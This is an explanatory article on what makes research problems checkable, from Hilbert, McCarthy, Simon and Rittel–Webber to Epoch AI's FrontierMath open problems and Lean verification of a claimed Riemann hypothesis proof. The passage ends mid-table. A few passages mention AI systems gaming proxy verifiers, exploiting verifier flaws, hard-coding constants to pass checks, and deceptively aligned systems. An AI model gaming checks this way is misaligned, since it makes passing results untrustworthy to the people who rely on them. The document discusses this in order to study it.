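# Checkable research problems and how their success criteria are set

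## What it means for a problem to be checkable

A research problem is *checkable* if people with no stake in the outcome, given its statement and a proposed answer, can decide whether the answer solves it and would all reach the same decision. Factoring is the standard example. Given the number 8,051, a solver has to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to it. Anyone who receives the answer 83 × 97 can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how the solver found it. Plenty of good research is not checkable in this sense. A mathematician can spend a career studying why some numbers are hard to factor, and publish useful results throughout, without ever reaching a point at which colleagues would agree that the work is finished.

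Mathematicians, computer scientists and planners have all tried to explain where this difference comes from. The difference also matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because many of its questions began as broad worries that came without a test.

### The four parts

A checkable problem has a *statement*, which sets the task; a *success criterion*, which a proposed answer must meet to count as a solution; and a *verifier*, the procedure, program or person that applies the criterion to a particular answer. A person or body, such as a journal editor, prize committee or client, then accepts the verdict and acts on it.

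The RSA Factoring Challenge is an example of a checkable problem. RSA is an encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and the company behind it, RSA Data Security, published a list of such numbers for the public to factor. The task was to find the prime factors of a number on the list, and the success criterion was that the reported primes multiply to that number. The rules required solvers to submit the line from the list, the factors, the date and a phrase about the method in a fixed format, and a program checked the report. The company then entered the first factorization of each number on an honor roll and noted whether it had awarded a prize.

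"Understand factoring" states a problem but gives no criterion for success. One reader would settle for a clear account of the best methods. Another would want to know why no fast method has been found, and a third would accept only a proof that none exists. A verifier has no shared criterion to apply, so each judge uses a private one and the verdict depends on the judge. Any of these readers could state a narrower problem. "Prove that no program factors every *n*-digit number in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of *n*" does have a criterion, because a proof is either valid or not. But that is a different problem from understanding factoring, and a mathematician could reasonably expect such a proof to leave the interesting part unexplained.

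The definition includes a neutral third party because a fact can be perfectly clear to one person and still be useless as a criterion. Economists make the same distinction in contract theory. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, contrasts whether it rains in a city tomorrow, which is verifiable, with whether one of its residents feels discouraged, which is not. People can therefore buy insurance against rain, because a court can enforce the contract. They cannot buy insurance against discouragement, because a court cannot verify the feeling, even if the person who has it is certain of it.

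### The classic definitions

David Hilbert gave an early version of the requirement in his 1900 Paris lecture, which set out 23 problems for the coming century. In the passage that DeLancey quotes in *Hilbert's Challenge*, Hilbert says that the correctness of a solution must follow in a finite number of steps from a finite number of hypotheses.

In his 1956 paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, John McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. If a proposed solution is right, the test must confirm this in a finite number of steps. If it is wrong, the test may either reject it in a finite number of steps or run forever.

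McCarthy could then define solving a problem mathematically. A Turing machine is the standard idealized model of a computer, and any test can run on one. Suppose all the machines are numbered, and let *f*ₘ(*n*) be the output of machine number *m* on input *n*, if it ever produces one. A problem is a pair (*m*, *r*), where *m* is the machine's number and *r* is the desired output. A solution is any input *g* for which *f*ₘ(*g*) = *r*. In the factoring example, the machine takes a pair of numbers and prints 1 if both are greater than 1 and their product is 8,051. Factoring 8,051 means finding an input that makes this machine print 1. The solver works back from the output to an input, which is the "inversion" in the title.

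One method for any well-defined problem is to try all the candidate solutions in order. The test may never stop on a wrong candidate, so the solver gives each one a limited number of steps and returns to it later with more. If a solution exists, this search finds it. If none exists, the search never produces enough information to justify stopping. It is also impractically slow, and McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays. This is partly because a pass-or-fail test gives a near miss the same result as nonsense. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for the 1956 workshop from which the field took its name, contains the same definition and the same criticism of trying every answer.

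McCarthy (1982), in *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, explained that he had written the paper in the summer of 1952 to clarify the meaning of the word "problem". The idea had not seemed a promising route to intelligent machines even then, because a solver that works only from the test uses none of the other information it might have. The definition has lasted better than the method, though McCarthy noted in the paper's last remark that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined, in particular those with many answers that are more or less satisfactory and no way to decide in reasonable time whether the current answer can be improved.

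Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computing, was much less willing to divide problems into two classes. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed six characteristics that people had at various times required of a "well structured" problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanizable process for applying it, that is, a success criterion and a verifier. The next three require that the solver be able to represent the starting point, the goal and the states between them; the possible moves; and any knowledge it might gain along the way. The fifth, for problems that involve acting on the physical world, requires that the solver's model reflect the laws of nature with complete accuracy. The sixth requires that all this take only a practicable amount of computation.

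Simon denied that these conditions add up to a formal definition. He called the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems vague and fluid, and described a "continuum of degrees of definiteness". One of his examples is finding a proof in formal logic. A mechanical proof checker can apply the criterion, but the solver may need an analogy or a model from outside the formal language, which breaks the condition on knowledge. In chess, "best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but no player can compute it, so a program maximizes an approximate score. An architect designing an original house starts with no definite criterion and discovers requirements during the work. Thinking about the heating, for example, reminds the architect that the house should hold 70 degrees when it is five below outside, and the heating system then becomes a fairly well structured problem. Simon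 described the whole as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". He thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that the world contains no well structured problems, only ill structured ones that somebody has formalized.

This threatens the idea of a checkable problem less than it first appears to, because most of Simon's conditions describe how a solver gets to an answer. Theorem proving fails one of those conditions but still fully meets the first. Checking whether an answer is right requires only the first condition and enough of the sixth for the verifier to finish. How much of the original wish the criterion captures is still a matter of degree. A proof checker tests everything the formal statement requires, while a list of heating requirements covers a small part of what the client hoped for in a house.

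In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, published the best-known argument that problems differ in kind. Their paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, calls a problem "tame" if its goal is clear and it is clear when the goal has been reached. Examples are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. Problems that lack both features are "wicked", such as where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate and what to do about crime.

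The first of Rittel and Webber's ten marks of a wicked problem is that it has no definitive formulation. In their example, if poverty means low income, its cause might be a weak economy, a lack of skills in the labor force, or poor health. The last two would bring schools and health services into the problem. Each way of stating the problem already implies a remedy, so nobody can write the statement first and look for solutions afterwards. The second mark is that a wicked problem has no stopping rule. Rittel and Webber wrote that social problems are never solved, at best "re-solved" over and over again. A chess player knows when the game has reached checkmate, but a planner can always try to do better and stops because time, money or patience has run out.

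Rittel and Webber's examples have a further difficulty that Simon's house does not. The house has a client, who can look at the finished building and declare it good enough. A tax rate affects millions of people who disagree about what is fair, and Rittel and Webber stress that a plural society has no undisputed public good to measure a policy against. Poverty therefore lacks both a criterion for success and anyone whose choice of criterion the others would have to accept.

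### When checking is easier than solving

Factoring is a popular example because finding a number's factors can be so much harder than checking them. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that if someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and publishes only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second. RSA-640, a smaller, 193-digit number from the factoring challenge, was factored in 2005. According to MathWorld (2005), the first stage of the computation took three months on 80 processors, and the second took about a month and a half on a cluster of the same size. The two 97-digit factors can be checked with a single multiplication.

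In computer science, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" comes with a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Factoring can be phrased as such a question by asking whether *N* has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than *k*. The certificate is a divisor *d*, and the program confirms that 1 < *d* ≤ *k* and that *d* divides *N* with no remainder. Long division on an *n*-digit number takes at most about *n*² elementary steps, or about 37,000 for RSA-640. Trying every candidate divisor up to the square root of *N* takes about 10^(*n*/2) trials, which is more than 10^96 for RSA-640. The team that factored RSA-640 used far better methods and still needed months.

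The class *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. Most researchers in the field believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that some questions are easier to check than to answer, whatever method the solver uses. For factoring, the evidence that checking is easier is that every solving method found so far is slow.

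The gap between the effort of solving a problem and the effort of checking an answer also depends on preparation. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei sorts everyday tasks by how long they take to do and to check. A sudoku takes long to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet takes a sentence to propose and years to test. Wei notes that work done in advance can often make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases spare the marker from reading the code. But someone can prepare these only if somebody can already solve the problem or at least describe its answer very closely.

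### When checking is harder

Checking a solution is not, in general, easier than finding one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, attributes the contrary intuition to the choice of examples. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the usual lesson drawn from it is only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

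The post's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops instead of running forever. This is trivial, since an empty program will do, but deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. If a program *H* could always correctly print whether any given program halts on any given input, one could write a program *D* that takes a program's text and uses *H* to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. *D* then loops forever if *H* prints "halts", and stops if *H* prints "does not halt". When *D* runs on its own text, it halts only if *H* printed "does not halt", and loops only if *H* printed "halts". *H* is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

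Several replies qualified the post's argument. One pointed out that the impossibility concerns a single procedure for all programs. For any particular program the question has an answer, which may be obvious. Another objected that the solver in the example provides a program without evidence. A requester could demand a proof as well, and reject any submission whose proof is too hard to follow. A third suggested a cleaner example, the semiprime, which is the product of exactly two primes. Semiprimes are easy to make, but the only known way to confirm one from the number alone is to factor it.

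It is hard to verify that a large number is a semiprime, the product of two primes, if the solver submits only the number. The check is easy if the solver also submits the factors, because programs can quickly test whether each factor is prime. The RSA challenge, which asks for the factors of a given semiprime, has the same criterion. Whether a problem is checkable therefore depends partly on the form in which answers must be submitted, and a person who sets a problem can often shift work from the verifier to the solver by requiring more information in the answer.

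The main disagreement in the thread was over how widely this fix applies. A defender of the example argued that sending back unclear answers works poorly when the supplier is looking for an answer that will fool the verifier, since the verifier then has to handle every possible trick. An opponent replied that a second party can point out the trick, and that confirming a correct accusation is usually easy. Both had in mind the dispute over whether alignment research is easier to check than to do.

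### One-sided checks and wrong verdicts

Many checks are *one-sided*, meaning that they can deliver one verdict but never the opposite one. For example, running a program can show that it halts but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year may stop tomorrow. McCarthy's definition allows such tests, since it lets them run forever on wrong answers. The commenters on halping programs encountered a one-sided check that works in the opposite direction. When somebody exhibits a security flaw in a piece of code, others can confirm it, if need be by carrying out the attack, but no number of failed attacks confirms that the code has no flaw.

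A verifier can also reach a definite verdict that is wrong. In a *false acceptance*, the criterion passes an answer that does not solve the intended problem. Suppose the criterion for factoring 8,051 is "two whole numbers whose product is 8,051", without the requirement that both be greater than 1. Then 1 × 8,051 passes. The verifier has applied the criterion correctly, but the criterion is flawed, and only someone who knew the purpose of the problem would notice. Simon's chess program can fail in the same way. It finds the move with the highest approximate score, which satisfies its criterion, but that move can be far from one that wins the game. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on training AI coding agents, states that every verifier people can build is a proxy for what they intend, and that training a model against the proxy widens the gap between the two.

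A *false rejection* occurs when the criterion fails an answer that solves the intended problem. One of the replies about halting programs suggested a simple test that accepts a program if it contains no loops and no recursive calls (calls by which a program runs itself again). Every program that passes this test halts, but the test also rejects some programs that halt, such as one that counts to ten with a loop and then stops.

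A verifier can avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything, or every false rejection by accepting everything, so anyone who sets a criterion has to decide which error is worse. *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for theorem provers, calls a proof verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if it finds only faults. An incomplete verifier therefore accepts some bad proofs, and an unsound one rejects some good ones. The notes treat completeness as more important, which seems right for proofs because someone whose good proof is rejected can rewrite it in smaller steps, whereas other people will build on a bad proof that is accepted.

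### Solutions and open-ended progress

*Open-ended progress* is work that improves understanding or methods without a stated finishing point. It is no less valuable than solving problems. Hilbert's 1900 lecture, translated into English as *Mathematical Problems*, contrasts Fermat's last theorem, a free invention of pure thought, with the three-body problem, which comes from astronomy and asks how three masses move under one another's gravity. Hilbert said that Henri Poincaré brought new methods into celestial mechanics because he took up the three-body problem afresh and came nearer to a solution. Astronomers were using those methods by 1900, before anyone had declared the problem solved.

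A checkable solution lets strangers rely on a result without repeating the work or trusting the person who did it, which makes prizes and contracts possible. When RSA-640 was factored, the longer numbers on the challenge's list still carried awards of $30,000 to $200,000. The sponsor could promise that money to anyone because checking a claim would require no judgment. The answer itself may be of little use, though. Hardly anyone needs the factors of RSA-640. Other mathematicians could use the method, but in the challenge's report format the method was only a phrase on one line, and it had no bearing on whether the factors were right.

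Checkable tasks are now also used to train machine learning systems, which can learn from their own attempts if a program scores them. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He says a task is more verifiable when people generally agree on what a good answer is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and success is graded rather than pass or fail. Graded scores would have helped McCarthy's blind search. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and have so far been solved. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few benchmarks that test whether hard-to-verify tasks are harder to train on.

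Someone must work out how to state a problem before anyone can check an answer to it, so open-ended work often has to come first. Simon granted that much problem-solving effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. But structuring a problem too early does damage, and Rittel and Webber thought it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as tame or to tame one prematurely.

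In 2023 a contributor to an online forum where alignment researchers discuss their work asked readers for the simplest concrete unsolved problem in their area. A problem counted as "concrete" if a neutral third party, given the statement and a proposed solution, could consistently determine whether the problem was solved. Explaining some theory well, for example, would not count. "Simplest" meant that, ideally, weakening any of the conditions would leave a problem that somebody had already solved. Failing that, it was enough for a simpler, related problem to have a known answer. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and its weaker version for odd numbers and three primes has a proof.

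This sense of "concrete" is stricter than the ordinary one. A project can name a particular model, a behavior and a first experiment without specifying what result would finish it. Many of the questions that alignment researchers care about are even less concrete. *What's in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment?*, another forum thread, collected entries such as how likely deceptively aligned systems (those that appear to share their developers' goals while pursuing others) are to emerge. To make that question concrete, a researcher would have to choose a class of systems and a way of training them, define a measurement of deception, and then persuade people who had worried about the original question that the measurement addresses it.

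## Answers that a program can test

When RSA Data Security published its list of numbers to factor, anyone could write a program to check an answer before one had been found. The program only had to test whether the proposed factors were greater than 1 and multiplied to give the listed number. Some unsolved problems in research mathematics work the same way. If a problem asks for an object with certain properties, a programmer can write a test for those properties before anyone has found the object or knows whether it exists.

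Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks the progress of AI, has collected problems of this kind in FrontierMath: Open Problems to find out whether AI systems can do mathematics that no human has done. It released a pilot of 14 problems early in 2026 and expanded the set to 50 in July. According to *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's announcement of the pilot, the group wanted programs to check the answers because mathematicians normally publish results as papers, which take a lot of work to check, and even experts make mistakes when checking them.

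### What comes with each problem

Working mathematicians propose most of the problems. In its call for proposals, Epoch AI asks for problems that at least two professionals have tried to solve and that probably have a solution. An ordinary program on an ordinary laptop must be able to check an answer in under an hour. Epoch pays the mathematicians to turn a proposal into a package with a write-up on the problem's history and significance, the exact prompt for the AI system, the verifier with its documentation and test cases, and a short survey in which the mathematician estimates, for example, how long an expert would need.

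The prompt has to be more exact than a mathematician would be with a colleague. One problem on the list concerns a polynomial's Galois group, which records the ways of exchanging the polynomial's roots that preserve the algebraic relations between them. Mathematicians had long wanted a polynomial whose Galois group is a particular group called M23. The prompt in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* requires such a polynomial to have degree 23 and integer coefficients of fewer than 100 digits each, and to be written in the syntax of Magma, an algebra program. A mathematician would accept longer coefficients, but the limit keeps the check manageable, at some risk of rejecting a correct answer.

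Testing the verifier is awkward because programmers usually test code on inputs whose correct output they know, and nobody has a correct answer to these problems. Epoch therefore tries its verifiers on variants with known solutions, which it calls warm-ups. The warm-up for M23 asks for a polynomial with the group M22, which mathematicians know how to construct. A verifier that rejected such a polynomial would have a bug. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the project's FAQ, Epoch also reviews the code, partly with AI systems.

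These trials have missed some faults in verifiers. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported in its change log that the verifier for a problem about surfaces with many singular points could not yet handle one of the methods described in the prompt. A month later it withdrew that problem and another about knots, because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". A warm-up shows only that the verifier accepts a familiar kind of answer, and a real solution may well be of a different kind.

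### A hypergraph problem in full

Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, contributed a problem about *hypergraphs*. A hypergraph is a set of points, called vertices, with a list of groups of those points, called edges, which can overlap. The task is to build a hypergraph with as many vertices as possible for a fixed number *n*. Every vertex must be in at least one edge, and for any selection of edges, at most *n* vertices can lie in exactly one of the selected edges.

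An edge with more than *n* vertices breaks the limit by itself, so a large hypergraph needs several edges. But if the edges do not overlap, every vertex counts when all of them are picked. The solver has to arrange the overlaps so that every selection covers enough of its vertices more than once.

Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, the write-up for the problem, illustrates the check with a small hypergraph. It has eight vertices and the edges {1,3,4,5}, {2,3,4,5}, {4,5,6,7} and {4,5,6,8}. Picking the first and third edges gives a count of four, because 1, 3, 6 and 7 each lie in exactly one of them, while 4 and 5 lie in both. Picking all four edges also gives four, because only 1, 2, 7 and 8 lie in exactly one edge. None of the 15 ways to pick at least one edge gives more than four, so the hypergraph passes for *n* = 4. If *H*(*n*) is the largest number of vertices a passing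 hypergraph can have, this example proves that *H*(4) is at least 8. A separate argument shows that it is exactly 8.

For *n* = 20, Brian and other mathematicians had proved only that *H*(20) lies between 64 and 71. The warm-up requires a hypergraph with at least 64 vertices and at most 20 edges, and the open version, called the single challenge, requires at least 66 vertices. According to the write-up, a target only one above the record might have been met by a trivial improvement, and a target close to 71 might have had no solution.

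A program can check an answer to the single challenge by going through every selection of edges. With twenty edges, there are 2^20 selections, about a million, and for each one the program counts the vertices that lie in exactly one chosen edge. This takes seconds, but each additional edge doubles the work, which is one reason to keep *n* small.

There are far too many candidates to find the hypergraph by trying them one by one. According to the write-up, a search in the smaller case of 45 vertices and *n* = 15 would face about 3.3 × 10^163 hypergraphs, even if every edge is assumed to have 14 or 15 vertices. A computer testing 10^18 of them per second would need about 10^138 years. A solver has to find some principle for arranging the overlaps, so Brian expected a solution to require a new idea.

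The full problem asks for that principle. Brian and Paul Larson had proved that *H*(*n*) is at least *k*ₙ, where *k*₁ = 1 and each later *k*ₙ is the sum of *n*/2 rounded down and the values of *k* for the two halves of *n* (if *n* is odd, one half is rounded down and the other up). For example, *k*₂ = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and *k*₄ = 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. The solver must beat this bound by a constant factor, meaning that *H*(*n*) ≥ *c* × *k*ₙ for some *c* greater than 1, and the improvement must already show at *n* = 15. The answer is a Python function that takes *n* and prints a suitable hypergraph within ten minutes for any *n* up to 100.

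No program can run this function on every *n*, so in such cases Epoch tests the submitted algorithm on integers that are too large for search and for which nobody knows a construction. An algorithm that succeeds on all of them very probably contains a general method, but the claim about every *n* still needs a proof.

The check can also confirm that an example works without showing that it is the largest possible. In 2022 an undergraduate, Lauren Ostrea, wrote a program that established *H*(7) = 17. Anyone can confirm her 17-vertex example by hand, but to show that no 18-vertex example exists, the program had to run overnight through all the possibilities. Nobody can do such an exhaustive search at *n* = 20.

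### The first AI solution

In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution to the full problem from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed it, and Epoch AI published his comments on the problem's page. He had earlier wondered whether the model's approach was possible, but it had seemed hard to work out. The approach removes an inefficiency in the construction that he and Larson had used, and brings the lower bound into line with the upper one. Before the solution appeared, Brian had estimated that an expert would need one to three months to solve the problem, and that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried.

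Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that other models could then solve the problem. Epoch used its own test setup and gave each model four attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and a standard version of GPT-5.4 succeeded twice each. Three other models, including the earlier GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, failed all four attempts. Epoch counted an attempt as successful if the verifier accepted the algorithm, whereas Brian's confirmation covered a mathematical argument. Epoch did not check whether the successful models could also prove the general result. A later project, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, put the result into a form that a proof checker can read.

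### An answer without an explanation

A *Hadamard matrix* of order *n* is an *n* × *n* table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every *n* divisible by 4. For about twenty years the smallest unsettled case was 668, and Epoch added that case to its list in February 2026.

The check compares every pair of rows. An order-668 matrix has 222,778 pairs, each with 668 positions, so a laptop finishes almost at once. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, and two others announced matrices for 668 and the eleven other open orders below 2000, and credited Anthropic's model Claude as part of the team. They published the matrices without saying how they found them. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) reports that some colleagues were annoyed by "one-tweet mathematics", in which the post is the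 mathematical object.

Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, confirmed all twelve matrices and then tried to work out their structure. The order-668 matrix is built from four sequences of 166 signs each, arranged in a known pattern with a border. Even with this structure known, there are 2^664 ways to choose the signs, or about 10^200. In five of the other matrices, the sequences are far more regular than in typical solutions, which suggests that the search considered only very regular ones. The order-668 matrix gives no such clue to how it was found, but it still settles the existence question because the criterion doesn't require a method.

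A student could program this check in a few lines, so nobody has to trust Epoch for it. Some of the other verifiers rely on specialized mathematical software. Epoch keeps all its verifiers private and sells access to help cover its costs. By the July launch, only OpenAI had bought access. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a similar set with public verifiers, and counts Epoch's secrecy as a weakness because it makes results harder to reproduce. Epoch offers to run the verifier for anyone who emails a solution, but an outsider then has to trust Epoch's verdict.

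### Evidence in place of proof

A verifier for a matrix can determine conclusively whether the answer is correct. Epoch also allows verifiers that provide only strong numerical evidence, and the FAQ gives the example of finding a fundamentally faster way to factor integers. The verifier can give the submitted program integers above a certain size and a time limit that no known method could meet. If the program returns the factors in time, they are certainly right, as in the RSA challenge. But the problem requires a method that works for all large integers, and the test shows only that the program can factor the ones it received. The program might exploit some accident in how the test numbers were chosen.

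Epoch says it aims to tune such verifiers until a pass almost certainly means that the solution is interesting in some way, which is a weaker claim than saying the solution is correct. When it announced the pilot, Epoch warned that a verifier might accept an answer that lacks the conceptual advance the mathematician had in mind.

HorizonMath takes a similar risk with formulas. Many of its 113 problems define a quantity by an integral and ask for an exact formula built from standard functions. The verifier evaluates the formula and compares it with a reference value, usually to 20 decimal digits. A wrong formula can match that many digits, and a solver could construct one on purpose by adjusting constants. Wang and colleagues therefore show at most five significant figures of the reference value in the prompt, although a solver able to evaluate the integral can compute the rest. They also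 use a language model to screen answers for forbidden devices such as hard-coded constants. They call a formula that passes a high-confidence conjecture until somebody proves it.

### Problems that may have no answer

Because most of these checks are one-sided, Epoch's list very likely contains problems that nobody can solve as stated, and no one knows which they are. Epoch added up rough guesses for each problem and estimates that the share is "very likely at least 10% and probably (hopefully) less than 40%", or roughly 5 to 20 problems in a set of 50.

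Epoch left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution. For example, a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be easy to check unless it were extremely large. But almost all mathematicians believe there is none, so an AI system's failure to find one would reveal nothing about the system. Epoch kept problems on which mathematicians are divided, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, an open question about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces.

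An object can also exist but be too large for the verifier to check. Epoch later withdrew a problem that asked for a counterexample in algebra because it was no longer confident that a small enough one existed. The verifier also cannot check a proof that a problem has no solution, so Epoch leaves that to mathematicians. Once they accept the proof, Epoch marks the problem as solved if AI did most of the work and removes it if humans did.

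This makes failure much harder to interpret than success. Daniel Litt, one of three mathematicians on Epoch AI's editorial board, writes that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". If AI systems solve 35 problems but none solves the other 15 for years, those 15 may be too hard for AI, or they may have no answers.

### What the format leaves out

Most open problems in mathematics cannot go on the list because they ask for a proof that something holds in every case. Dan Romik, another board member, points out that disproving the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but proving it would not. A disproof could consist of one number that breaks the rule, which a program can test, while a proof would have to cover infinitely many numbers.

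The list accordingly favors constructions and algorithms, and therefore combinatorics and number theory, where mathematicians look for them more often. Building a new theory rarely produces an object that a program can test. Epoch acknowledges this bias and adds that AI may be especially good at checkable problems. If so, rapid progress on the list would be weak evidence of how well AI can do in the rest of mathematics.

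Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, treat the restriction as a serious drawback, and their own set of problems asks for formal proofs instead. Their criticism deserves some attention because Adamczewski works at Epoch and Thomas Bloom is the third member of the editorial board. In his commentary for the board, however, Bloom defends the format as a complement to formal proof. A system can submit an object found by an obscure route without writing an argument that a proof checker will accept. In many areas, writing that argument is harder than finding the idea. Epoch had avoided the proof checker Lean partly for this reason.

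### Keeping "solved" apart from "important"

A program can confirm that an answer is correct, but it can't assess how important the answer is. Epoch has mathematicians rate each problem's importance on a four-tier scale before anyone solves it.

| Tier | Standard in the full set | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Posed at least ten years ago; at least two independent teams have worked on it | A family of graphs that improves a known bound |
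| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were at this level | Certain algebraic surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | The typical person in a broad field, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial with Galois group M23 |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any field would want to know | An algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one |

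The unknotting number is the fewest times a knot's strand must pass through itself to undo the knot. In July, Epoch withdrew its knot problem, which concerned this number, because of the verifier, so a very important problem can still be poorly suited to checking by a program.

When several tiers seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lower one, because it would rather promote a result later than demote it. Even so, in July 2026 it removed Brian's hypergraph problem, which had been solved by March, because in hindsight the problem fell short of the lowest tier. The solution is still correct. Epoch gave no details, but the conjecture dates from a 2019 paper, and the lowest tier now requires a problem to be at least ten years old.

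Epoch records an AI solution on the problem's page when the verifier accepts it, but adds it to the headline chart only after a mathematician confirms it. Litt expects this human review to remain essential, because some verifiers may test something weaker than the problem requires, or contain a flaw that a model can exploit.

Problems about breaking a record need their own success criterion, because there is always another record to break. Epoch marks such a problem as solved once somebody beats the record that stood when Epoch added it. Mathematicians had put significant effort into that record, so beating it should be a meaningful result. Few people will have tried to beat the new record, so a further improvement might be easy. Epoch plans to keep testing AI systems on the new targets without counting them. If somebody beats the original record with a simple trick that everyone had overlooked,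 Epoch says it will report this on the problem's page.

Epoch's verifiers also don't establish whether a human or an AI solved a problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the number of problems solved by AI at three on July 31. On August 11 Epoch marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, because one of the solvers had said there was no sharp line between the human reasoning and the AI's. The next day it provisionally marked the order-668 matrix as solved by AI, until the team explains who contributed the main ideas. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously, and relabeled several earlier solutions. Epoch suggests that anyone who needs a simple division between human and AI solutions count these as AI solutions, which puts the total at four or more.

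## Answers that are proofs

When a problem asks for a proof that something holds in every case, the answer is an argument, and the verifier has to check its steps. Mathematicians have always done this by reading one another's work, and they can now also use a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs that appear to settle two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a proof assistant accepted both before mathematicians understood how the arguments worked.

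### Expert readers

The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear first in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. If the institute thinks the case merits it, it then convenes a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine the solution.

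The institute judges acceptance by how other mathematicians respond to a solution, and may consider the number and quality of the papers, conferences and awards that concern it. It takes no direct submissions, keeps its deliberations private and does not have to explain its decisions. If it cannot decide whether a solution is correct, it may award nothing.

These rules leave a great deal to discretion, but the waiting period makes false acceptance less likely. Referees miss errors, and often a gap is found only when somebody tries to build on the result. Two years is not always long enough. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the flaw. The wait also delays the acceptance of correct proofs, and a correct proof that too few people bother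 to read may never be accepted.

The rules also allow for a badly worded problem. For most of the seven, a counterexample can win the million-dollar prize if it really resolves the question. If the problem survives with new wording or without a special case, the finder may receive only a small award from other funds, and the prize is not awarded.

### What a Lean check certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A user first states the theorem formally, for example that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all natural numbers *a* and *b*. Every term in the statement needs a definition, which usually comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The user then writes the proof, often as short commands such as "argue by induction on *b*". Lean expands these commands into a full derivation in which each step applies one of Lean's basic rules.

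A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the derivation and accepts it only if every step follows and the last one yields exactly the stated theorem. The commands can therefore be complex or even contain bugs, since the kernel checks whatever they produce.

The user can also ask Lean which axioms a proof depends on. Most proofs built on Mathlib use no more than three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to contain something, and the third lets a proof treat related objects as the same object. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets a user skip a step and come back to it later. A skipped step shows up in the list of axioms, as does any further assumption the user has declared.

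An accepted proof shows that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. People still have to judge whether the axioms are reasonable and whether the statement means what the mathematician intended.

The check of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much work it takes to get even that far on a disputed claim. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at inputs with real part ½. If it is true, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their predicted distribution. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the new Hadamard matrices in August, released a 17-million-line proof in Lean that he had worked out with Anthropic's model Claude.

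A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Meanwhile, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had run checks with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and posted the results. Together, these checks covered most of the ways such a claim can fail.

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, which was already in Mathlib |
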